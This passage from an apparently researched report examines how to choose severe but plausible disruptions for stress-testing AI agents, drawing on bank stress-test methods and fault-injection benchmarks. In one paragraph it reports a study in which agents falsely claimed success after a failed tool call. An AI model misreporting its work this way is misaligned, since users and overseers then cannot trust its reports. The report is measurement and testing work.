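That point has a distance of √7, or about 2.65. Multiplying both coordinates by 3/2.65 moves it to the boundary at about (2.83, 2.27), where the loss is 7.94, or $794,000. This is the worst plausible scenario. The price rise is large even though prices matter half as much as delays, because a long delay makes a price rise likely.

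The Basel Committee also wanted stress tests to suggest ways of reducing risk, which is what "useful" refers to in the title of Breuer and colleagues' paper. In this example, delays account for $567,000 of the worst loss and prices for the other $227,000. The company would therefore consider holding more stock before it considered negotiating fixed prices for substitutes.

Testers often want to stress only some factors. If they set the delay to 3 and leave the price at its average, the distance is 3.46 and the loss is 6. If they instead set the price to 1.5, its expected value given that delay, the distance falls to 3 and the loss rises to 7.5. The second scenario is more plausible and more severe. Breuer and colleagues proved that, of the usual ways to treat the unstressed factors, setting them to their conditional expected values gives the most plausible scenario.

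Fault injection in agent tests usually changes one thing and leaves the rest of the environment normal. If a test closes a port for three weeks but every substitute supplier still quotes its usual price, the test is less realistic, and easier for the agent than a real closure would be.

### What happens with more factors

If the factors follow a normal distribution, a region of radius 3 contains about 99% of outcomes when there are two factors, but only about 2% when there are twenty. This happens because each factor's deviation adds to the total distance from the centre. With twenty factors, half of outcomes are more than 4.4 from the centre, so an ordinary week would usually fall outside the "plausible" region.

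Enlarging the region until it contains 99% again increases the radius to about 6.1 and doubles the worst loss, from 7.94 to about 16. This happens even if the eighteen added factors are unrelated to the company's losses, so an analyst could double the estimated loss from the worst plausible port closure by adding rainfall in eighteen distant cities to the model.

Breuer and colleagues call this the dimensional dependence of maximum loss. Fixing the radius instead of the share of outcomes inside it solves the problem. At a radius of 3, the worst loss stays at 7.94 no matter how many irrelevant factors the analyst adds, because moving an irrelevant factor uses distance without increasing the loss. *Extremely (un)likely*, by Mouy, Archer and Selmi, describes a related method for generating extreme but plausible scenarios, and irrelevant factors don't affect that method either.

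The radius then measures how extreme the worst loss is, rather than what share of all possible outcomes the test covers. In the example, a radius of 3 means that the worst loss is three standard deviations above the average loss. Under the normal model, the company would exceed that loss about once in 740 periods, or once in 185 years if the data are quarterly. A designer who finds this too cautious or too lax can change the radius. Doing so means making the judgement that the Basel Committee left open, but expressing it as a radius lets other people check it.

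### Starting from the loss

A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable outcome and searches for the most plausible scenario that would produce it. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) quotes Basel guidance from 2009 that starts from an outcome such as insolvency or a breach of capital requirements. Mathematically, the test reverses the worst-case search by minimising the distance for a fixed loss instead of maximising the loss at a fixed distance.

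Suppose a loss of 10, or $1 million, would breach the manufacturer's agreement with its bank. The most plausible scenario that produces this loss lies in the same direction as before, (2.5, 2), but further out, at about (3.57, 2.86). Its distance is 10/√7, or about 3.78. Under the normal model, the company would lose at least $1 million about once in 13,000 periods.

The reverse test has a practical advantage because managers often find it easier to name a loss that would ruin them than to choose a radius. The result can also be reassuring if the nearest ruinous scenario is very far away, whereas a worst-case search always returns a worst case, even when it is harmless.

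The European Central Bank (ECB) chose this approach for its 2026 test of geopolitical risk, which covers 110 banks. Each bank has to identify events that could reduce its core capital ratio, a measure of its own funds relative to its risky assets, by at least 300 basis points (three percentage points). Hurlin and colleagues offer a formal way to do this. Their scenarios combine an index of geopolitical risk, based on how often newspapers report on wars and international tensions, with economic variables such as interest rates. They use a model to translate each combination into loan defaults, losses, and finally a capital ratio. They then select the most probable combination that breaches the limit while geopolitical risk is higher than today. They call this the "design point", a structural engineering term for the most probable point at which a structure fails.

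Their most useful addition for scenario designers is a way to avoid relying on that single point. They set geopolitical risk to several levels in turn and, at each level, find the most likely economic conditions that would cause a breach. The manufacturer could do the same with its delivery delays.

| Delivery delay (standard deviations) | Least unlikely price rise that brings the loss to 10 | Distance |
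|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 3.57 | 2.86 | 3.78 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.0 |

The third row is the design point. The second and fourth rows are nearly as plausible, but they describe different events. In the second, a bidding war for substitutes adds $400,000 to the $600,000 cost of the delay. In the fourth, a longer delay costs $800,000 and substitutes add only $200,000. An agent could handle one well and the other badly, so both are worth testing. The first row is so unlikely that the company can ignore it.

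Hurlin and colleagues generate many such candidates, keep those whose probability is close enough to that of the design point, and narrow them to a list of typically 5 to 12. They start the list with the design point and repeatedly add the candidate furthest from those already on it, which prevents near-duplicates. This matters most when different events could cause the same loss. The manufacturer could lose $1 million because of a closed port or an enormous mistaken order, and a search that started near one might never find the other.

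Hurlin and colleagues set their threshold by multiplying the bank's capital ratio by 0.97, which they present as a counterpart to the ECB's 300 basis points. For a bank with a ratio of 15%, this gives a threshold of 14.55%, whereas subtracting 300 basis points would give 12%. A reverse test with the higher threshold would find a much milder scenario.

They also score each scenario by the probability of an outcome at least as far from the centre, and recommend this score for comparing different models, but it brings back the dimension problem. The manufacturer's $1 million scenario scores 0.08% in a model with two factors and 82% in a model with twenty, although the company is no more likely to lose the money. The scores can be compared only between models with the same number of factors.

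### Going beyond the worst event on record

All these calculations depend on the fitted distribution being right far from the average, where there are few observations. Deo (2026) argues in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* that a model can match how each factor varies and how the factors correlate, yet still be wrong about how disasters happen. For example, the model's large losses might come mostly from one extreme shock, when real ones come from several shocks at once.

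A possible remedy comes from large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that deals with very rare events. When something very unlikely happens, it nearly always happens in one of the least unlikely ways. Deo therefore calls a severe scenario plausible if it is close to the most likely ways for a loss of that size to occur. This definition needs no radius, because the behaviour of the risk factors and the loss function determine which ways are most likely.

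Deo's method stretches real observations instead of drawing new ones from a fitted formula. It multiplies the largest factor in each observation by a number s, and the smaller factors by less. Suppose the manufacturer uses two ports, and s is 2. A week with delays of nine days at one port and one day at the other becomes a week with delays of 18 days and about 1.2 days. A week with nine days at both becomes 18 days at both. Stretching therefore preserves whether the delays are mainly at one port or at both. The method then keeps the stretched observations whose loss exceeds the chosen level.

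Deo tested this on a simulated reinsurance network with 10 sources of loss and 30 companies, using between 250 and 1,000 observations. The target was a loss that occurs once in 1,000 draws, so most of the samples contained one such loss or none. The stretched observations closely reproduced the true distribution of these losses. Deo compared them with a Gaussian copula, a common way to join separate distributions using correlations. Even with the correct distribution for each factor, the copula produced no losses of that size in 100,000 draws, whereas the true model would have produced about 100.

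The experiment used data simulated from a model that suits the theory, which assumes that the probability of extreme values falls quickly. The theory doesn't cover supply disruptions whose lengths follow a power law, under which very long ones are less rare. The method also can't introduce a type of event that is missing from the data. If a supplier's factory has never closed, its closure is recorded as zero in every observation and stays at zero when the data are stretched.

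### When there is no distribution to fit

The manufacturer may have some data, but too little to estimate the correlation precisely. With five years of quarterly figures, an estimated correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.77. If a scenario puts both delay and price 2.5 standard deviations above average, its distance is 3.4 at the bottom of that interval and 2.7 at the top, so the manufacturer can't tell from the data whether the scenario falls within the radius of 3.

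The shape of the distribution matters even more. Suppose the factors keep the same variances and correlation but follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. The $1 million loss then occurs about once in 275 periods instead of once in 13,000. The company could seldom tell from twenty observations which distribution is right. The design point does not change, so the company can trust the method's choice of scenario more than the probability it assigns to that scenario.

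Many disruptions to agents don't suit this kind of distance because they either happen or don't. If a factory has a 1% chance of closing in a year, recording closure as 1 and normal operation as 0 gives a standard deviation of about 0.1. A closure is then about ten standard deviations from the average, so a radius of 3 would exclude it as implausible despite its 1% chance. For a kind of faulty software update that has never happened before, the company may not even have an estimate of the probability.

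The loss function can be missing too. In the example, the company knew that its loss was 2x + y. When an agent is involved, the loss also depends on what the agent does, which is what the test is supposed to find out. Risk and Resilience Hub's *Scenario Testing*, a practitioner's post on operational resilience, treats severity as an outcome of the test rather than an input. Its example is losing a key outside provider for 24 hours, which seems moderate beforehand but can turn out very differently in a well-run exercise. It recommends starting with broad, shallow tests and going deeper wherever the system behaves unexpectedly. The PocketOS deletion supports this view, since nobody would have rated a credential mismatch as severe. But a company still has to choose where to begin, and testers can't try every mild disruption to see which ones turn out to be severe. Automated searches that run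 the agent in a simulator reduce this problem, because they measure the loss instead of calculating it from a formula.

Reverse stress testing works better without the mathematics than the worst-case search does. Hurlin and colleagues note that banks also do it qualitatively, using expert judgement to construct scenarios that would break them. The manufacturer could start from a production line that stands still for more than two days and work backwards. For that to happen, the warehouse would have to run out of a part, with no other supplier able to deliver in time and nobody noticing early enough to act. A port closure alone would probably not be enough, because a buyer watching the stock would order elsewhere. But if the port closed while the stock data were out of date, deliveries would stop and the buyer would get no warning. The manufacturer can't say how likely this scenario is, but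 every step is believable, and the agent can be tested on it.

### How supervisors apply the standard to AI

British regulators are working out what a severe but plausible AI scenario would be. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a report by members of parliament, called in January for AI-specific stress tests. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the tests were meant to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems, and the committee criticised regulators for a "wait and see" approach.

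Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Breeden rejected the criticism but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable for understanding AI. Breeden wrote that the evidence so far showed financial firms had not adopted agents in ways that threatened the whole system, although this could change quickly. By the end of June, Breeden was more worried. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports a warning that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic.

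In one project described in the April letter, the Bank and its international counterparts are developing simulations to find the conditions under which AI agents that trade in financial markets would herd, meaning that they would all buy or sell together. If many agents respond to falling prices by selling, they push prices down further. The work could also explore whether giving the agents different objectives would reduce the effect.

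A test of one agent would miss this, because each agent's decision to sell may be reasonable on its own. The purchasing agent could cause a similar problem. Suppose a thousand manufacturers use it, and a port closes. If every copy picks the same substitute supplier, that supplier will run out of parts, even though each copy's choice would have passed a test of that copy alone.

The Bank's other exercises mostly test financial firms, with AI as a possible cause of their troubles. Its system-wide exploratory scenario examines how a shock would spread between banks, investors and other institutions. The current exercise covers private markets and begins with a "severe but plausible" shock to global supply and geopolitics, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). It also includes a fall in the value of AI companies and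 a setback to the technology's development. In October, officials were discussing whether the next exercise should cover turmoil caused by AI, but had not decided.

The operational tests are closer to the disruptions an agent would meet. The 2026 test, which firms join voluntarily, explores the failure of a cloud provider, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. The 2027 test will include a scenario involving frontier AI (the most capable models). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. The Bank of England announced the plan in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026). In the report's summary, the Financial Policy Committee also says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents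 and groups of interacting agents.

Much of the concern behind the 2027 scenario is about attackers. A joint statement by the Financial Conduct Authority, Bank of England and Treasury says that frontier models have greater cyber capabilities than a skilled human practitioner, and work faster and at lower cost. In a survey cited by Business Quarter, 88% of responding firms expected these capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. An industry group has already published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies.

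| Exercise | Whose behaviour it tests | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Herding simulations | Trading agents as a group | The agents are the subject of the test |
| Current system-wide exercise | Investors, asset managers and banks | AI companies lose value as part of a wider shock |
| Next system-wide exercise | The financial system | A possible source of the shock, still undecided |
| 2026 operational test | Firms that depend on a cloud provider | No stated role |
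| 2027 operational test | Firms and the wider sector | A source of operational disruption |

A company that tests its own agent can borrow scenarios from this list, but it needs different criteria for success. In the cloud scenario, a bank succeeds if customers' payments keep going through. It might do that by switching off its agents and having staff do the work, but then the test wouldn't show how the agents handle an outage. The manufacturer could run the same scenario to see whether, once the service returns, its purchasing agent checks which orders it has already placed.

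## How do current agent tests choose their disruptions?

Most researchers who test AI agents start with a list of technical faults that software engineers already know, such as timeouts and garbled replies, and decide by hand how often each one occurs. A few place each fault at a chosen step of a chosen task. Both groups use fault injection, usually at the boundary between the agent and its tools, because a program can interfere there without changing the agent. Researchers seldom start from a threshold on likelihood or severity.

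### How fault injection works

An injector is a small program between the agent and its tools. In a typical design, it does four things for each tool call:

1. It intercepts the request.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the fault rate, it picks a fault from a weighted list.
3. It passes on the tool's real reply, alters it, or withholds it and returns an error.
4. It records what it did.

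Testers can repeat the same sequence of random draws by giving the random-number generator the same starting value, called a seed. They also need a record of which faults occurred, so they can distinguish an agent that survived a fault from one that never encountered it. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) keeps the normal log entry for the affected call and marks it as faulted, so testers can compare the run with one without faults.

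*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives the usual reason for injecting faults: many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. The pump manufacturer would have to wait a year to see 100 timeouts, but 50 tasks would be enough with an injector that makes one call in five time out.

### Random faults at hand-set rates

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines eight fault types: timeouts, dropped connections, temporary and permanent rate limits (refusals because the agent has called too often), partial replies, changed data formats, stale data and empty replies. At its three intensity levels, 7.5%, 17.5% or 27.5% of tool calls fail. Gupta calls the conditions "production-like" but doesn't derive these rates from production data. The mix of faults also changes between levels, so a drop in performance could come from the mix as well as the rate. Gupta ran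 only the middle level and a fault-free baseline.

Gupta's experiments include 1,280 runs but only 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. For 960 of the runs, Gupta combined three degrees of rewording the instructions with two fault levels, two agent designs and two models, and ran each combination twice on each task. One design, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and the other, Reflexion, adds self-criticism after a failure. Faults lowered reliability by 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion. Rewording cut the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

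The other 320 runs compared types of fault. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when all the faults were timeouts and 93.75% when they were all rate limits, and Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. But each percentage comes from only 80 runs, so the comparison is between 79 successes and 75. If the two faults were equally harmful, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in five. The paper is dated January 2025 but appeared in January 2026. The models it tested (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) are several generations old, so its design is more useful to a tester now than its scores.

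*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tests 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research questions and 26 airline customer-service requests, using a single fault probability of 0.2. Its fault injector selects the type of each fault from a different mix.

| Share of injected faults | Gupta, middle level | *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* |
|---|---|---|
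| Timeout | 25% | 30% |
| Rate limit | 25% | 20% |
| Server or network error | None | 40% |
| Partial reply | 20% | 5% |
| Changed data format | 15% | None |
| Stale data | 15% | None |
| Malformed or empty reply | None | 5% |

Both mixes are meant to resemble production, but problems with the data in a reply make up half of Gupta's faults and a tenth of those in the other mix. Neither paper gives data to support its percentages.

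The fault score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is the agent's accuracy with faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, 12 of the 15 agents score 0.95 or higher. Their scores for reworded instructions are lower and more varied, from 0.76 to 0.96. The rewordings imitate how people type, with abbreviations and small errors. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but have trouble with reworded instructions.

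The injector itself may explain part of this. According to the published pseudocode, once the injector has drawn a fault, it retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees the fault only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

So only 2.1% of calls return a fault, about a tenth of the stated rate. An agent making ten calls per task would meet no faults in about four of every five tasks, whereas in the rewording test it gets a reworded instruction every time. The paper's text describes the retries as the agent's own, so the pseudocode may not match the code that ran. If it does match, the scores are near-perfect partly because the agents rarely met a fault. The cap also raises scores, because an agent that happens to do better with faults still gets exactly 1. The researchers caution that their faults cover only a small part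 of what agents meet in use and leave out changes such as a new version of a tool's interface.

### Faults placed on purpose

Random injection makes it hard to compare agents fairly, even with the same seed. If the seed makes every agent's fourth call fail, that call may look up a price for one agent and place the order for another, so the two face different tests.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) decide in advance which tool will fail and what it will return. If several tools could do the same job, the one the agent tries first fails and the others keep working. An agent therefore can't avoid the fault by happening to pick a working tool, and every model gets the same bad reply.

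Current agent tests choose faults by combining two properties, whether the fault is explicit or implicit and whether it is transient or permanent. An explicit fault returns an error message, while an implicit one returns a well-formed reply with wrong content. A transient fault affects only the first call to a tool, while a permanent one affects every call. For the purchasing agent, a price lookup that returns one error and then recovers is explicit and transient. Stock data that are out of date on every call are implicit and permanent.

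The benchmark has 400 tasks, and each appears once without a fault and once with each of the four combinations, which makes 2,000 test cases. Every combination gets the same number of cases, however common it is in practice. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted how often an agent recovered once it had met the fault, by retrying, finding another route or giving up when no route existed. The conditional failure rate is the remainder. These are the average recovery rates when the prompt warned the agents that tools might fail:

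| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81% | 38% |
| Implicit | 28% | 18% |

The warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate under implicit transient faults from about 6% to 28%. Without faults, the model completed 77% of tasks. A company whose agent gets no such warning in normal use should leave it out of the test too.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap with 12 fault types and five agent configurations. On average, agents passed about 90% of runs when a tool failed outright, but only about half of runs when the data were bad.

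These results are compatible with the near-perfect fault scores from Princeton, where nine in ten faults were explicit and many calls recovered before the agent noticed anything. A manufacturer that read only one of the studies could conclude that agents handle faults well or badly, depending on which one it chose. Even within *When Tools Fail*, the overall result depends on the mix of faults. Weighting the four combinations equally gives an average recovery rate of 41%. If 85% of faults were explicit and transient and the other three kinds made up 5% each (an illustrative mix), the same agents would average 73%.

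A test can isolate one behaviour further by fixing everything that happens before it. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models a ready-made record of a failed tool call and checked how they reported it. The 100 tasks covered five types of failure. Under the baseline instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that the record didn't support, and an instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%. The purchasing agent might make this mistake by telling a plant manager that bearings are on order when the order has failed. But a test with a ready-made failure can't show whether the agent would have avoided the failure or found another supplier.

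### What the name of a fault leaves out

Two tests can inject the same error and get different results because the error reaches the model in a different form. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied this in 13 open models in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. They scored three kinds of error, chosen because each has one correct next action, not because of how often it occurs in practice. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the call when the error names a value to change, and stop and tell the user when the agent lacks permission.

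Their first study used 60 invented scenarios with each kind of error. When a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, five of the six models in the main experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and put the error in a note in the user's message, those five almost always acted correctly. The same change could also do harm. In the second study, Llama 3.3 70B normally stopped after 95% of errors it couldn't fix, but after only 2% when a note with guidance replaced the failed call. When the failed call stayed and the note came afterwards, it stopped after 100%.

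Woo and colleagues then built this last form of delivery into the software that runs the models. On the tasks from *When Tools Fail*, the change raised success under explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but it made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. The researchers fixed their plans before collecting data, which guards against choosing the analysis to suit the results, but they put only part of the second study in a public registry. The experiments used models of at most 70 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for the largest models. Still, the manufacturer's scenario for a failed price lookup should specify the wording of the error and where it appears in the conversation.

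The researchers used read-only tools in their controlled scenarios, where a retry is harmless. With an ordering tool, the injector can return a timeout error without running the tool, or it can run the tool and withhold the reply, in which case a retry buys the bearings twice. The algorithms in Gupta and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* both return a timeout without running the tool. An agent that always retries would do well in those tests but could still place duplicate orders at the manufacturer, so its testers need to include timeouts that happen after the order has gone through.

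Independent random draws also tend to make faults short. If each call has a 17.5% chance of failing, three attempts in a row will all fail about 0.5% of the time, so an agent that keeps retrying will nearly always get through, which it wouldn't in a long outage.

AgentChaos (2026) includes faults that persist. It disrupts a different connection, the one between the agent and the AI model behind it, by altering or withholding the model's replies. Its designers wrote 65 fault configurations and tested five agent systems with four models. Success on the first attempt fell by as much as 50 percentage points. Persistent faults could cancel out the advantage of a sturdier agent design, and combining faults in the content of replies increased the losses.

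The most useful result for choosing scenarios is that empty replies and replies cut off partway did more damage than the faults that looked most severe, because the systems carried on as if nothing had happened. Both were also hard to trace afterwards, and cut-off replies were diagnosed correctly only 4.3% of the time. The credential mismatch at PocketOS also looked milder than it was.

### Where severity comes in

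Severity enters these tests late, if at all. Most score a run only as a success or a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* goes further and grades the harm after each run. A language model reads the record, looks for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and scores each error from 0 to 10. The researchers convert these scores into three weights: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. A run with several violations gets the weight of the worst one. Then

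safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average weight of those runs)

Suppose one purchasing agent breaks a minor rule in 4% of its runs, while another wipes the company's order history in 1%. (These figures are illustrative.) Their scores are the same:

1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99

Kaplan and Garrick saw this problem in multiplying probability by consequence. The researchers partly address it by also reporting the two factors separately and by leaving safety out of the overall reliability average.

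The weights also compress differences in severity. The worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, whereas a $10 million production stoppage costs the manufacturer 10,000 times as much as a $1,000 duplicate order. The conversion also treats scores from 6 to 8 as medium severity, although the judging model's instructions describe them as high and give exposure of personal data as an example. A company could replace the weights with its own dollar estimates and then compare the measured harm with the thresholds it uses to select scenarios.

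None of the tests described here uses severity to decide where to inject a fault. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives a read-only lookup and an irreversible refund the same fault probability. *When Tools Fail* labels each of its 270 tools by whether it fetches information, transforms it or acts on the outside world, and 123 are in the last group. The benchmark uses these labels to build sensible tasks, but testers could use similar ones to concentrate faults around actions that are hard to undo. For the purchasing agent, they would inject more faults just before and after it places an order, and fewer while it reads product descriptions.

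### What round-number fault rates can show

An artificial fault rate is easy to justify when the aim is to measure the conditional failure rate, because the likelihood of a fault has to be estimated from another source anyway. High rates produce enough faults to measure, and fixed rates let other researchers repeat the comparison. Testers can instead rely on faults that occur naturally. Woo and colleagues describe one benchmark, MCP-Atlas, that runs agents against live services with real rate limits and mismatched data formats, but testers can't reproduce the same faults for the next model.

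An overall success rate under artificial faults can be misleading as a forecast. Gupta advises readers to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but the size of that discount depends partly on the 17.5% fault rate Gupta chose. With a tenth as many faults, the discount would probably be smaller even though the agents were no better.

A high fault rate can also distort the conditional failure rate, because it puts several faults in the same task more often. At 17.5% per call, more than half of the purchasing agent's ten-call tasks would contain at least two faults, compared with about one in 22,000 at a rate of one fault per 1,000 calls, if faults are independent. An agent that has just seen two errors may become more careful or run out of attempts, and neither shows how it would respond to a single fault. Testers can reweight the results to correct for an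 inflated rate, but only if they have recorded which faults occurred in each run. For the purchasing agent, it would be simpler to inject one fault per task, report each fault type separately, and test combinations as separate scenarios.

Even a realistic rate wouldn't make up for missing kinds of disruption. Existing tests cover several of the manufacturer's eight disruptions reasonably well, including timeouts, stale data and changed data formats. They cover disruptions at the supplier's factory or the port much less well. An injector at the tool boundary can make tools fail, but when a factory closes, every tool may still work while nothing arrives. To test that, the manufacturer needs a simulated supplier whose behaviour changes over days or weeks.

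Practical guidance comes closer to choosing disruptions by likelihood, though without numbers. In *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells companies to prepare experiments for the failures "most likely to affect agent reliability" and run them at least monthly. In related guidance, AWS recommends reviewing the scenarios every quarter and adding failures seen in production. A company can improve its list this way but still can't estimate the likelihood of a failure it hasn't yet had. Among research tests, the fault injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) is an exception to hand-set rates because it takes its mix of faults from incidents reported in 1,774 public software projects.

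## Can incident records show which faults are likely?

Instead of setting fault rates by hand, testers can count the faults that people have reported. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, by Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, does this for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a vendor-neutral standard for connecting agents to tools on separate servers. The researchers' fault injector, MCP-Injector, draws faults from a profile, a weighted list that they built from bug reports.

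### From bug reports to a fault profile

In September 2025, the researchers used two online directories to find 1,774 public software projects that provide MCP tools. From each project they collected up to 200 recent threads in which developers report bugs or propose changes, and 57,240 threads remained after filtering. The language model GPT-4o then classified each thread by whether it described a failure, what kind of failure it was and how long the fault persisted. Besides permanent and transient faults, the researchers included intermittent ones, which come and go in bursts.

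Most of the threads (42,411) described no failure, and the model could not fully classify another 1,005. That left 13,824 reports.

| Failure | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error message | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Wrong content in a valid format | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
| No reply | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Invalid format | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
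| Delayed reply | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake in the content | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Total | 12,616 | 1,104 | 104 | 100% |

Six kinds of failure and three kinds of persistence make 18 combinations. The injector selects each combination with a weight equal to its share of the reports. For a permanent explicit error,

weight = 9,075 / 13,824 = 0.656

About two-thirds of the faults the injector draws are permanent explicit errors. Permanent faults of all kinds make up 91.3% of the profile, and transient faults only 0.75%.

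To check the classification, two researchers independently labelled 117 threads, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.93 for the kind of failure and 0.80 for persistence. The sample contained five threads from each category, or all of them if there were fewer than five. This is a good test of whether the definitions are clear but a weak check on the counts, because it covered only five of the 42,411 threads that the model had classified as non-failures. If the model had misclassified 5% of those, the profile would be missing more than 2,000 failures, and a sample of five would probably not have revealed it.

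### What the agents did under this profile

The researchers tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran in three agent frameworks, which pass the model's requests to its tools and return the results. In each framework, each model ran each of 25 tasks three times without the injector, three times with an injector that changed nothing, and three times with the fault profile, for a total of 1,350 runs.

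Another language model scored the results from 0 to 10. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23, a drop of 60%. Under faults, the smaller model finished 95.6% of its runs without crashing or running out of time, and the larger one finished 91.1%. The score still fell by 57% among tasks that the agents finished both with and without faults.

The larger model kept about the same share of its normal score as the smaller one, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. Zhu and colleagues found a small advantage for larger models in *When Tools Fail*. Among the six open-weight models they tested, a tenfold increase in size went with about 18 percentage points more success on fault-free tasks and 5 points more recovery from faults. At that rate, a sixfold increase would add about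 4 points of recovery, probably far too little for the MCP-Injector experiment to detect.

The framework may matter more than model size. Agents in the LangChain framework lost the least, and those in the other two lost 0.8 to 0.9 points more. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, partly because agents in one of the other frameworks made more tool calls and so encountered more faults.

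The permanent faults in the experiment were also probably broader than those in most bug reports. A report might describe one tool that rejects one date format until someone fixes the bug. When MCP-Injector draws a permanent fault, it affects every tool from the agent's first call to the end of the run. The purchasing agent would lose its stock, price and ordering tools together at the start of a task. That scenario is worth testing, but its likelihood differs from that of a typical bug.

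The profile also gives no weight to the case where nothing goes wrong. Of the 421 fault-condition runs in which the agent called a tool, 395 had at least one fault. The 60% drop is therefore an estimate of what happens once a fault has occurred, not a forecast of performance in ordinary use.

### Reported faults and actual faults

The researchers say the main limit of their profile is that its weights give the relative frequency of each fault among reported failures, not the rate at which calls fail. If the purchasing agent makes 100,000 calls a year, the profile is equally compatible with ten faults and with ten thousand. The failure rate can't be calculated from the reports because nobody counted the successful calls.

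Even the relative frequencies depend on what people choose to report. Developers have much more reason to file a bug report when a tool fails every time than when a call fails once and works on the next try. A thread also counts once in the profile, whether the fault hit one call or a million.

Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that their source over-represents persistent, reproducible failures, so they call the result a stress profile. They add that the profile's shape is consistent with a study of 520 software faults from 18 space missions, in which 61.4% recurred reliably under the same conditions. This is only loose support, since 61% is well below 91% and the space study counted defects rather than the failures they caused.

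A sensitivity check shows how much the reporting bias could matter. Suppose people report transient faults k times less often than other faults. The profile contains 104 transient faults and 13,720 others, so

true transient share = 104k / (104k + 13,720)

| Transient faults reported less often by a factor of | True share of transient faults |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 0.75% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 100 | 43% |
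| 1,000 | 88% |

If transient faults are under-reported by a factor of more than about 132 relative to other faults, they are the majority. Nobody has measured this factor, but 100 isn't far-fetched, because software often repairs a transient fault before anyone notices. For example, Woo and colleagues describe a plug-in for Google's agent framework that retries a failed tool up to three times. The classification may also undercount transient faults, because in 744 threads GPT-4o identified the kind of failure but not its persistence. If all 744 were transient, the transient share would rise from 0.75% to 5.8% before any correction for under-reporting.

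The correction would make agents seem to cope better. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, agents that had been warned about faults recovered from 81% of transient explicit faults and 38% of permanent ones. If every fault in the profile is explicit and all non-transient faults are permanent, the expected recovery rate is about 38% with the published weights and about 57% if people report transient faults 100 times less often.

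Bug reports are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than how often it does. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) examined 407 resolved reports from 279 projects and found that the most common faults involved server and tool configuration. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists 27 kinds of fault, including replies that wrongly report success, and recommends them as a basis for fault injection. On this evidence, the manufacturer could add "ordering tool reports success but places no order" to its list of disruptions without claiming to know how often it happens.

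### Why other tests found smaller losses

The 60% drop seems to conflict with *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which found that most agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when faults were injected. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap.

Fault persistence is a strong candidate for explaining why the two tests' results differ. In MCP-Injector, most faults never cleared, while in the other test, retries may have cleared most faults before the agent saw them. When Zhu and colleagues varied persistence but kept the models and scoring the same, it made a large difference.

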